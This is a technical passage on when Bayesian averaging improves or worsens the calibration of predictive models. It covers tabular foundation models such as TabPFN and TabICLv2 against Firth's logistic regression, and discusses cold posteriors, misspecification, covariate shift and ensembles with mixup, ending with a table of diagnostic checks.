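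With 200 patients and an event rate of 10%, Firth's method was clearly overconfident, with median calibration slopes of 0.72 to 0.75. TabICLv2 was less overconfident, with median slopes of 0.83 to 0.85. TabPFN-3.5 was slightly underconfident, with median slopes of 1.02 to 1.19 for 200 and 500 patients. A prior that gives a lot of weight to weaker or more irregular relationships than the true one would cause this underconfidence, just as a uniform prior makes predictions for a heavily biased coin too moderate.

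Ebrahim's main measure was the integrated calibration index (ICI), the average distance between the predicted risks and a smooth curve of the true risks. TabPFN-3.5 was better than Firth's method by more than a preset margin in only four of the 48 scenarios, those with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events. Its ICI was 0.005 to 0.008 lower in those four, and the ICI of Firth's method was 0.019 in the simplest of them. He classed the two methods as equivalent in the other 44. However, the margins were so wide that even predictions equal to the true risks counted as equivalent to Firth's method in 12 scenarios, so a result of "equivalent" doesn't rule out a real difference.

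The advantage was more common in another 1,000 simulations, where Ebrahim drew the settings at random and included up to 30 predictors. He estimated that each of the three networks had an ICI more than 0.01 lower than Firth's method in 25 to 38% of these designs, and more than 0.01 higher in none. The gains were mostly in small samples with many predictors, where point estimates are most overconfident. A model fitted to these results predicted small losses with 3,000 patients.

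The simulation does not show how much of the gain came from averaging, because the networks also have a different prior from Firth's method and can represent curves and interactions that its logistic regression cannot. None of the baselines averaged a logistic regression over its posterior, an alternative that would have needed little computation. Fitting Firth's method to 3,000 patients and predicting took 0.07 seconds, compared with about a minute for TabPFN-3.5 on a modest graphics card.

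A large sample did not guarantee good calibration either. With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 10%, Firth's method, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 each produced a model whose average risk, intercept and slope were all close to ideal in between 63 and 78% of the training samples. The calibration theorem allows this variation because it guarantees calibration only on average over many datasets.

### A temperature that undoes the calibration

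For TabICLv2, the share was only 8 to 13%. By default, TabICLv2 divides every logit by a temperature of 0.9, which makes predictions more extreme. If the original probabilities were perfectly calibrated, this would lower the calibration slope to exactly 0.9, and Ebrahim found slopes close to that. When he set the temperature to 1, the slope was close to 1 and the share rose to 62 to 71%. The change in the share looks dramatic because his criterion requires a slope of at least 0.9, which is about where the default put it, but the default also roughly doubled the ICI.

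The effect is worse for rare events, because nearly all their logits are far below zero. Dividing the logit by 0.9 turns a risk of 3% into 2.1%. With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 3%, TabICLv2's average predicted risk was more than 0.6 percentage points too low. The problem doesn't show up in two-class benchmarks based on AUC or accuracy, because a temperature changes neither. The 2025 version of TabPFN also used a temperature of 0.9 by default, while TabPFN-3.5 uses 1.

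### Evidence from real data

On real patients, Ebrahim again found that the advantage shrank as the sample grew. To predict death within 14 days of a stroke, he trained models on British patients and tested them on patients from other countries. With 200 training patients, the ICI of TabPFN-3.5 was 0.024 lower than that of Firth's method, but with 3,000 the difference was 0.0005. He calls these results exploratory because he had to depart from his registered plan for the real data.

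Other clinical comparisons are mixed, and most give only a Brier score, which combines calibration with discrimination. On one hospital dataset in *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, TabPFN scored 0.124, compared with 0.134 for both logistic regression and CatBoost. In *Utilizing prior-data-fitted networks and in-context learning*, which predicts brain haemorrhage after stroke treatment, TabPFN scored 0.051 on patients from outside the development data, compared with 0.053 for logistic regression and 0.047 for XGBoost. XGBoost had the best Brier score despite a lower AUC than TabPFN (0.931 compared with 0.955), which suggests its probabilities were better calibrated.

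*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve older methods on twelve tasks with 788 to 139,528 patients. TabPFN-2.5 had a higher AUC than the best older method on only two tasks, though most differences were within 0.02. The researchers picked the best older method for each task after seeing the results, which favours the older methods. They did not report calibration.

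*TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) provides broader evidence from outside medicine. It used TabPFN to classify images, text and audio that other networks had first converted into lists of numbers. Across 22,820 comparisons, TabPFN had the best average rank on both log loss and ECE, while logistic regression ranked slightly better on accuracy. We would expect this pattern from averaging, though ranks do not show how large the gains were. TabPFN's calibration got worse when it received all the numbers instead of a reduced set.

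### Is the output really Bayesian?

The near-exact match with Gaussian processes is good evidence that a PFN can approximate a marginalised prediction. *Universal priors* (2026) adds evidence from a related problem, estimating many parameters whose prior is unknown. In cases simple enough to compute the exact Bayesian estimate, a pretrained transformer came very close to it.

On inputs longer than those in training, that transformer behaved as though it had raised the likelihood to a power α before applying Bayes' rule. For the coin, this would change the prediction to (αh + 1)/(αn + 2). With α = 0.1, 300 heads in 300 tosses would count as only 30 in 30, so the prediction would be 0.97 instead of 0.997. This matters for TabPFN because Hollmann and colleagues trained it on synthetic datasets with at most 2,048 training cases and 160 features, but recommend it for 10,000 cases and 500 features.

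TabPFN also departs from exact averaging in ways that a user can check. An exact marginalised prediction does not depend on the order of the columns when the prior treats them alike. TabPFN's output does, so the software shuffles the columns several times and averages the results. Another check is to add a case with an invented label to the training set. If the output is Bayesian, the current prediction must equal the average of the predictions after each possible label, weighted by the probabilities the network now gives to those labels. The coin passes, because after three heads

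0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 4/6 = 0.8

Passing such checks would show that the predictions are consistent with each other, but not that the prior suits the data. TabPFN's prior is a long program whose settings the developers chose partly by performance on real datasets, so it is hard to say which real tables it represents well. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a variant, Real-TabPFN, that is trained further on real data, so the program no longer fully defines the prior. In *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, McCarter concludes from experiments with the first TabPFN that theoretical guarantees and benchmark results are not enough, and that researchers should test each trained network directly.

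The network also provides no posterior over parameters. A doctor cannot use it to find the probability that a coefficient is positive, or to tell whether a prediction of 0.5 reflects disagreement between plausible models. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) instead trains a transformer to approximate the posterior. The transformer's approximation was closer to the reference posterior than a Laplace approximation was, but results against variational methods were mixed.

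## When does marginalising fail to help or make calibration worse?

The calibration theorem assumes that the prior and the model are right, that the posterior is exact, and that new cases resemble the training cases. Some violations of these assumptions leave the averaged predictions overconfident, and others pull them too far towards one half.

### A uniform prior and a rare event

Suppose a hospital has given a new drug to ten patients, and none of them had a particular side effect. Under a uniform prior, the marginalised risk for the next patient is (0 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 1/12, or 8.3%. If the true risk is 0.1%, this is about 80 times too high. The Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/11, or 4.5%, which is still 45 times too high.

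A uniform prior puts 99% probability on risks above 1%, and ten patients provide too little evidence to overcome that. Over repeated samples, the average prediction stays more than twice the true risk until the sample reaches about 1,000 patients. Knowledge of similar drugs would help much more than a few extra patients. For example, a prior based on such knowledge, with a mean of 0.2% and the weight of ten patients, gives an estimated risk of (0.02 + 0)/(10 + 10), or 0.1%.

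The maximum likelihood plug-in prediction of 0 is much closer to the true risk, with a squared distance of 0.000001, compared with 0.0068 for the marginalised prediction under the uniform prior. But the plug-in prediction's log loss becomes infinite as soon as one patient has the side effect, so averaging then helps by log loss even though it hurts by squared distance.

It is harder to see what a prior implies in a neural network. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew the weights of a 20-layer image network from a standard Gaussian prior and looked at its predictions for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Each random network favoured its own few classes for nearly every photograph. The average over 100 networks was close to uniform across the ten classes, so checking only the average would have missed the problem.

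A small training set does not guarantee that averaging is the safer choice. Wenzel and colleagues also shrank the training set and compared averaging with a MAP estimate based on the same prior and likelihood. On CIFAR-10, the averaged predictions got worse only gradually, while the MAP estimate's log loss rose sharply. On the IMDB film reviews, the averaged predictions quickly got worse in accuracy and log loss. Wenzel and colleagues call these results inconclusive but suspect the prior, which has the most influence when data are scarce.

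### Rare classes

An approximate posterior can make rare events look too common even if the prior is reasonable. Moderation then raises nearly every predicted risk, which is one reason the O/E ratio fell in the simulations by Sadatsafavi and Riley.

MacKay's formula adds to the problem because it can overstate the averaged risk. For a plug-in risk of 1% and a logit variance of 1, the exact average over the Gaussian is 1.6%, but the formula gives 2.0%. With a variance of 4, the figures are 4.4% and 5.4%. An analyst can avoid this part of the error by computing the integral numerically.

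Lisboa, Vellido and Wong (2000) addressed the bias in *Bias reduction in skewed binary classification with Bayesian neural networks*. Their correction moderates predictions towards the overall frequency of the class instead of towards one half. In MacKay's formula, one can do this by measuring each logit from b, the logit of the overall frequency:

p ≈ σ( b + (μ − b) / √(1 + πs²/8) )

Suppose the overall frequency is 1%, so b is −4.6, and a patient has a logit of −3 with variance 1. The plug-in risk is 4.7%. The usual formula raises it to 7.3%, while the corrected one lowers it to 3.8%. Under the corrected formula, a patient with a logit of b keeps a risk of 1%.

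Lowering a high-risk patient's predicted risk makes sense when estimation error has spread out the fitted logits, because the true logits then lie closer to the average logit, which is far below zero for a rare event. A prior that shrinks the coefficients but not the intercept has a similar effect before any averaging over parameters. Both approaches depend on a good estimate of the overall event frequency. With two events among 200 patients, the estimate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

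### A wrong model and unlimited data

The influence of a poor prior usually fades as data accumulate, but a wrong model can distort the posterior however much data there is. Grünwald and Langford (2004), in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, prove this with a set of classifiers that output only yes or no. To apply Bayes' rule, they assume that the best classifier is wrong with the same probability θ in every case, and they put a prior on both the classifier and θ.

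In one version of the example, a good classifier is wrong in 20% of cases, and each of infinitely many bad ones is wrong in 35%. The bad classifiers guess independently at random in the 70% of cases that are hard and are always correct in the other 30%. Their error rate is 50% in hard cases and zero in the rest, so the assumption of a constant θ is false.

Of 100 training cases, about 70 are hard. A given bad classifier guesses all 70 correctly with probability 2⁻⁷⁰, but the list is infinite, so some classifier will, and the first typically appears around position 2⁷⁰. The theorem covers priors that fall slowly along the list, roughly in proportion to 1/k at position k, so this classifier has a prior probability of about 2⁻⁷⁰. It fits the training data perfectly, so its likelihood is 1 at θ = 0.

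The good classifier makes about 20 errors, and its likelihood at the best-fitting θ is

0.2²⁰ × 0.8⁸⁰ ≈ 2⁻⁷²

Ignoring smaller factors, prior times likelihood is therefore four times as large for the lucky classifier as for the good one. With 1,000 cases, the exponents are −700 for the lucky classifier and −722 for the good one, so the ratio grows to about four million. More data makes the conclusion worse because the likelihood penalty for the good classifier's errors grows slightly faster than the prior penalty on the lucky one.

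The lucky classifier would also be very overconfident. Since it made no training errors, the best-fitting θ is 0 and the model gives its predictions a probability of 1, but 35% of them are wrong on new cases. Averaging over all the classifiers does not restore the accuracy of the good one. To prove this, Grünwald and Langford make the bad classifiers slightly worse than random on hard cases, so that their errors do not cancel in a vote. The largest gap in error rate that their theorem guarantees is about 16 percentage points, when the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time. The theorem does not cover the calibration of the averaged probabilities.

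The MAP classifier fails in the same way, so this result doesn't favour point estimates. The minimum description length method, which picks the classifier that allows the shortest description of itself and the labels together, also fails. The failure requires a set of classifiers that can label arbitrarily many points in every possible way, which logistic regression with a fixed number of features cannot do. Grünwald and Langford concede that most Bayesian classifiers output graded scores instead of yes or no, and they had not extended the result to those.

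One remedy is to down-weight the likelihood by raising it to a power α below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. With α = 0.5 and 100 cases, the good classifier's likelihood becomes 2⁻³⁶, so it gets far more posterior weight than the lucky one, whose prior is still 2⁻⁷⁰. Versions of this idea include SafeBayes and fractional posteriors. If the model is right, however, down-weighting makes the posterior wider than necessary.

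Another remedy is to choose the classifier with the smallest value of

training error + √( [ln(1/P(c)) + ln m] / (2m) )

where P(c) is the classifier's prior probability and m is the number of training cases. With 100 cases, the lucky classifier scores about 0.52. The good one scores 0.36 if its prior probability is one half. Grünwald and Langford prove that this rule approaches the lowest possible error rate as data accumulate. However, it selects a single classifier and does not provide calibrated probabilities.

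### Cold posteriors

In deep learning, researchers found that the opposite adjustment improved predictions. A tempered posterior has the density

p_T(θ | D) ∝ [ p(D | θ) p(θ) ]^(1/T)

T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. Values below 1 give a more concentrated, "cold" posterior, and as T approaches zero only the MAP estimate remains. Setting T to 0.1 is equivalent to counting every training case ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. This temperature changes the spread of the parameters before averaging, whereas temperature scaling changes the logits the model outputs.

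Wenzel and colleagues sampled from tempered posteriors for the CIFAR-10 and IMDB networks. On CIFAR-10, averaging at a temperature of 1 predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network, but averaging at temperatures below 0.1 predicted better. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling improved the Brier score and ECE as well as accuracy and log loss.

Their extrapolation to infinitely many samples indicated that drawing more would not have closed the gap. They also tested small networks on artificial data generated from the prior and the model. T = 1 was best on this data, as the theory of averaging over a correct posterior predicts. This suggested that the prior or the likelihood caused the effect on real data.

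Data augmentation is one possible cause of the cold posterior effect. The CIFAR-10 network trained on many altered copies of each photograph, but the likelihood counted each photograph only once. If the copies add information, the posterior at T = 1 is too wide, and cooling compensates. Using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Izmailov and colleagues found that networks performed near-optimally without cold posteriors, and they attributed most of the effect to augmentation. But augmentation cannot be the only cause, since Wenzel and colleagues had also found the effect on IMDB without it.

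Laurence Aitchison's *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2021) proposes another explanation, based on how researchers curate benchmark datasets. Suppose they keep a photograph only if three annotators agree on its label. If each annotator would call an ambiguous photograph a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, all three will call it a cat with probability 0.343 and a dog with probability 0.027. Therefore, 93% of such photographs that stay in the dataset are labelled "cat". These labels are much less noisy than a single annotator's, and the usual likelihood does not account for this.

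*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) argues that the standard likelihood only slightly penalises a network that gives the correct label of a clear photograph a probability of 0.7. Many such networks therefore keep substantial posterior weight, and their average is underconfident. Cooling increases the penalty, which amounts to assuming less label noise. According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), modelling the noise correctly removes only part of the cold posterior effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that curation, augmentation and the prior can each produce the effect alone.

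Work since 2024 has focused on what these causes have in common. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a wrong model or prior leads to the effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits the data. It also argues that a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior for a different likelihood and prior. The tempered probabilities p(y | x, θ)^(1/T) no longer sum to one over the classes. Dividing them by their sum Z gives a valid likelihood with less label noise, and the leftover factors Z can go into the prior. With two classes and T = 0.5, Z is 0.50 when the predicted probability is 0.5 and 0.98 when it is 0.99, so the new prior favours networks that are confident about the training inputs. Wenzel and colleagues had rejected an earlier version of this argument that changed only the likelihood.

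The approximation method can also make the predictive variance too large. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, study the variational method that treats every weight as independent. In the earlier example of two correlated weights, this method made the variance of their sum far too small. But if a case's logit is the difference between the weights, the method gives it a variance of 0.38 instead of the correct 0.20.

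The wide directions matter because the training data cover them best, and most new cases resemble the training cases. Under a prior that treats all directions alike, the posterior is narrowest where the training features vary most. Odgers and colleagues prove for linear regression that the approximate predictive variance is on average too large for cases like the training data, even if the model and prior are correct. Cooling then brings the predictions closer to those of the exact posterior. For cases unlike the training data, they find that a temperature above 1 works better.

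The most recent comparison, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin's *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), combined seven approximation methods with four families of priors on three image datasets, without data augmentation, and varied the temperature T from 1 down to 0.0000001. The prior family made little difference. The cold posterior effect was strong for variational methods with independent weights, mixed for the Laplace approximation, and weaker for methods that train several networks and push them apart.

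Cheng and colleagues advise choosing the approximation method first, then tuning T on validation data, before trying simple changes to the prior. They kept the settings within each prior family fixed and tuned the training for accuracy, so their results are weaker evidence about well-tuned priors or calibration. Tuning T also requires held-out labels, which is a problem in small samples, as it is for temperature scaling.

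### New cases unlike the training cases

A classifier often has to classify cases that differ systematically from its training cases, such as photographs from a noisier camera. In the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study, averaging beat a MAP estimate on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but on heavily pixelated versions of them, averaging was right only 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the MAP estimate.

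*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why this happens. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, which the network receives as zero. The weights attached to those pixels therefore never affect a training prediction. If the prior treats them as independent of the other weights, their posterior is the same as their prior. A MAP estimate sets them to zero, where a Gaussian prior is highest, but posterior samples give them random values.

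The random weight values do no harm until a test image has noise in its corners. Suppose 100 corner pixels take values of +1 or −1, and each weight has a prior variance of 0.01. The input to a unit in the first layer then gains a random term with variance 100 × 0.01 = 1. Positive and negative values of this term do not cancel in the average output, because the usual activation function replaces negative inputs with zero. If the unit's input would otherwise be zero, its average output rises from 0 to 0.40. The noise therefore changes the averaged prediction in ways unrelated to the digit.

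The same argument applies to any linear combination of features that is constant in the training data. In linear regression, the random term averages out of the mean prediction. In binary logistic regression with a Laplace approximation, it only pulls the probability toward 0.5, which is a reasonable response to an unfamiliar case. The accuracy problem arises in models that are nonlinear in their parameters.

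Small training sets have more of these unconstrained directions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but 50 images can vary in at most 49 directions. Izmailov and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST subsets.

| Training images | Accuracy, MAP estimate | Accuracy, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

These test images came from the usual test set, so averaging can lose accuracy on scarce data even without a deliberate distribution shift. The experiment did not measure calibration.

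The results were less one-sided on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where calibration was measured for a small network. Marginalising gave a better mean log loss and ECE than the MAP estimate, but it was worse on both for the strongest pixelation and for one type of noise. Under severe corruption, an ensemble of ten MAP estimates was much better calibrated than either. Each member of the ensemble keeps the unused weights near zero, so the ensemble avoids the problem by approximating the posterior less faithfully.

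As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior for the first layer that has little variance in directions where the training features hardly vary. Its covariance, computed without labels, is αS + εI, where S is the covariance matrix of the features, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. This prior generally made the averaged predictions more accurate on corrupted images, though they were still less accurate than the MAP estimate's on images with altered contrast.

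The new prior did not help with a different kind of shift. In one experiment, ten pixels revealed the correct digit in every training image but not in the test images. For a fully connected network, accuracy was 90.8% with the ordinary Gaussian prior, 88.7% with the MAP estimate and 87.0% with the new prior. The misleading pixels varied a lot in training, so the new prior allowed large weights on them.

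### Averaging models that are already calibrated

Averaging can make a model underconfident if another method has already removed its overconfidence. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, tested this with ensembles of 30 networks trained on small datasets using mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog", so the networks learn to make less confident predictions.

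A single network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images without mixup was very overconfident, with an ECE of 0.207. Mixup reduced the ECE to about 0.07 and left the networks slightly underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery averaged the predictions of networks trained with mixup, then applied one temperature to the average. The table shows the results of each step.

| Dataset and training images | ECE, single | ECE, averaged | ECE, averaged then scaled | Log loss, single | Log loss, averaged | Log loss, averaged then scaled |
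|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 0.073 | 0.139 | 0.049 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 | 0.054 | 0.178 | 0.021 | 2.18 | 1.91 | 1.79 |
| Imagenette, 1,000 | 0.145 | 0.182 | 0.035 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Eye scans, 5,000 | 0.030 | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| MNIST, 500 | 0.064 | 0.084 | 0.021 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Averaging made the ECE worse on every dataset but improved the log loss. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 66% to 71%, and this gain outweighed the loss of calibration. Confidence did not rise with accuracy, so the averaged predictions became more underconfident.

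Temperature scaling the averaged predictions corrected most of the miscalibration and needed few labels. For CIFAR-10, Rahaman and Thiery set aside only 50 of the 1,000 images to fit the temperature. The mean ECE was 0.049, but it varied with the choice of those 50 images, with a standard deviation of 0.029. The best temperature was always below 1, which makes predictions more extreme. They suggest that a similar mechanism may explain cold posteriors.

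Averaging can make calibration worse if each network has already been calibrated. In Rahaman and Thiery's experiments on the full CIFAR-100 training set without mixup, averaging reduced ECE from 0.098 for single networks to 0.059. Calibrating each network with its own temperature reduced the ECE of single networks to 0.021, but averaging the calibrated networks raised it to 0.132. Fitting one temperature after averaging gave an ECE of 0.034.

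A short formula explains the overcorrection. For a two-class problem, let C be the Brier score minus the average of p(1 − p). C is zero for a calibrated model, and for models with the same Brier score it is higher when their predictions are more confident. If the models have weights wᵢ that sum to one, then

C(average) = Σᵢ wᵢ C(pᵢ) − Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ E[(pᵢ − pⱼ)²]

If every model is calibrated, the first sum is zero, so C for the average is negative whenever any two models disagree. For example, the two risk models that each used one of two features disagreed by 0.4 in half of all cases, so C for their equal mixture is −½ × ½ × 0.4² = −0.04, and the mixture was underconfident.

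This does not contradict the calibration theorem, because single draws from a correct posterior are overconfident by exactly the amount that averaging removes. After three heads in three tosses, the posterior variance of the coin's probability of heads is 0.027 under a uniform prior. A single draw from this posterior has an expected C of twice that variance, or 0.053. Averaging over many draws reduces this to zero. Networks trained with mixup or already calibrated by temperature scaling have no such overconfidence to remove.

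*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) uses five clusters of artificial data to illustrate the problem. An ordinary ensemble of four networks was extremely confident almost everywhere except at class boundaries. A single network trained with mixup was more moderate, and an ensemble of such networks was confident only very close to the training clusters. The paper's remedy is to apply mixup only to classes on which the model is overconfident.

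### Checks before using averaged predictions

Each of these failures suggests a check that needs only the training data and a modest number of held-out or new cases.

| Condition | Expected miscalibration | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The prior makes rare events improbable | Risks too high | Simulate risks from the prior and compare them with known frequencies |
| The class is rare and the posterior is a wide Gaussian | Risks too high in total | Compare predicted and observed totals in cross-validation |
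| The model is wrong and the set of classifiers is very rich | Often overconfidence | Halve the weight of the likelihood and see whether held-out log loss improves |
| The likelihood overstates label noise, or the approximate posterior is too wide | Underconfidence | Try several posterior temperatures below 1 on held-out cases |
| New cases vary in directions that were constant in training | Either direction, often with lower accuracy | Look for features or combinations that vary only in the new cases, and compare with the plug-in prediction |
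| The averaged models are already calibrated or strongly regularised | Underconfidence | Estimate the calibration slope after averaging; a value above 1 calls for a temperature below 1 |
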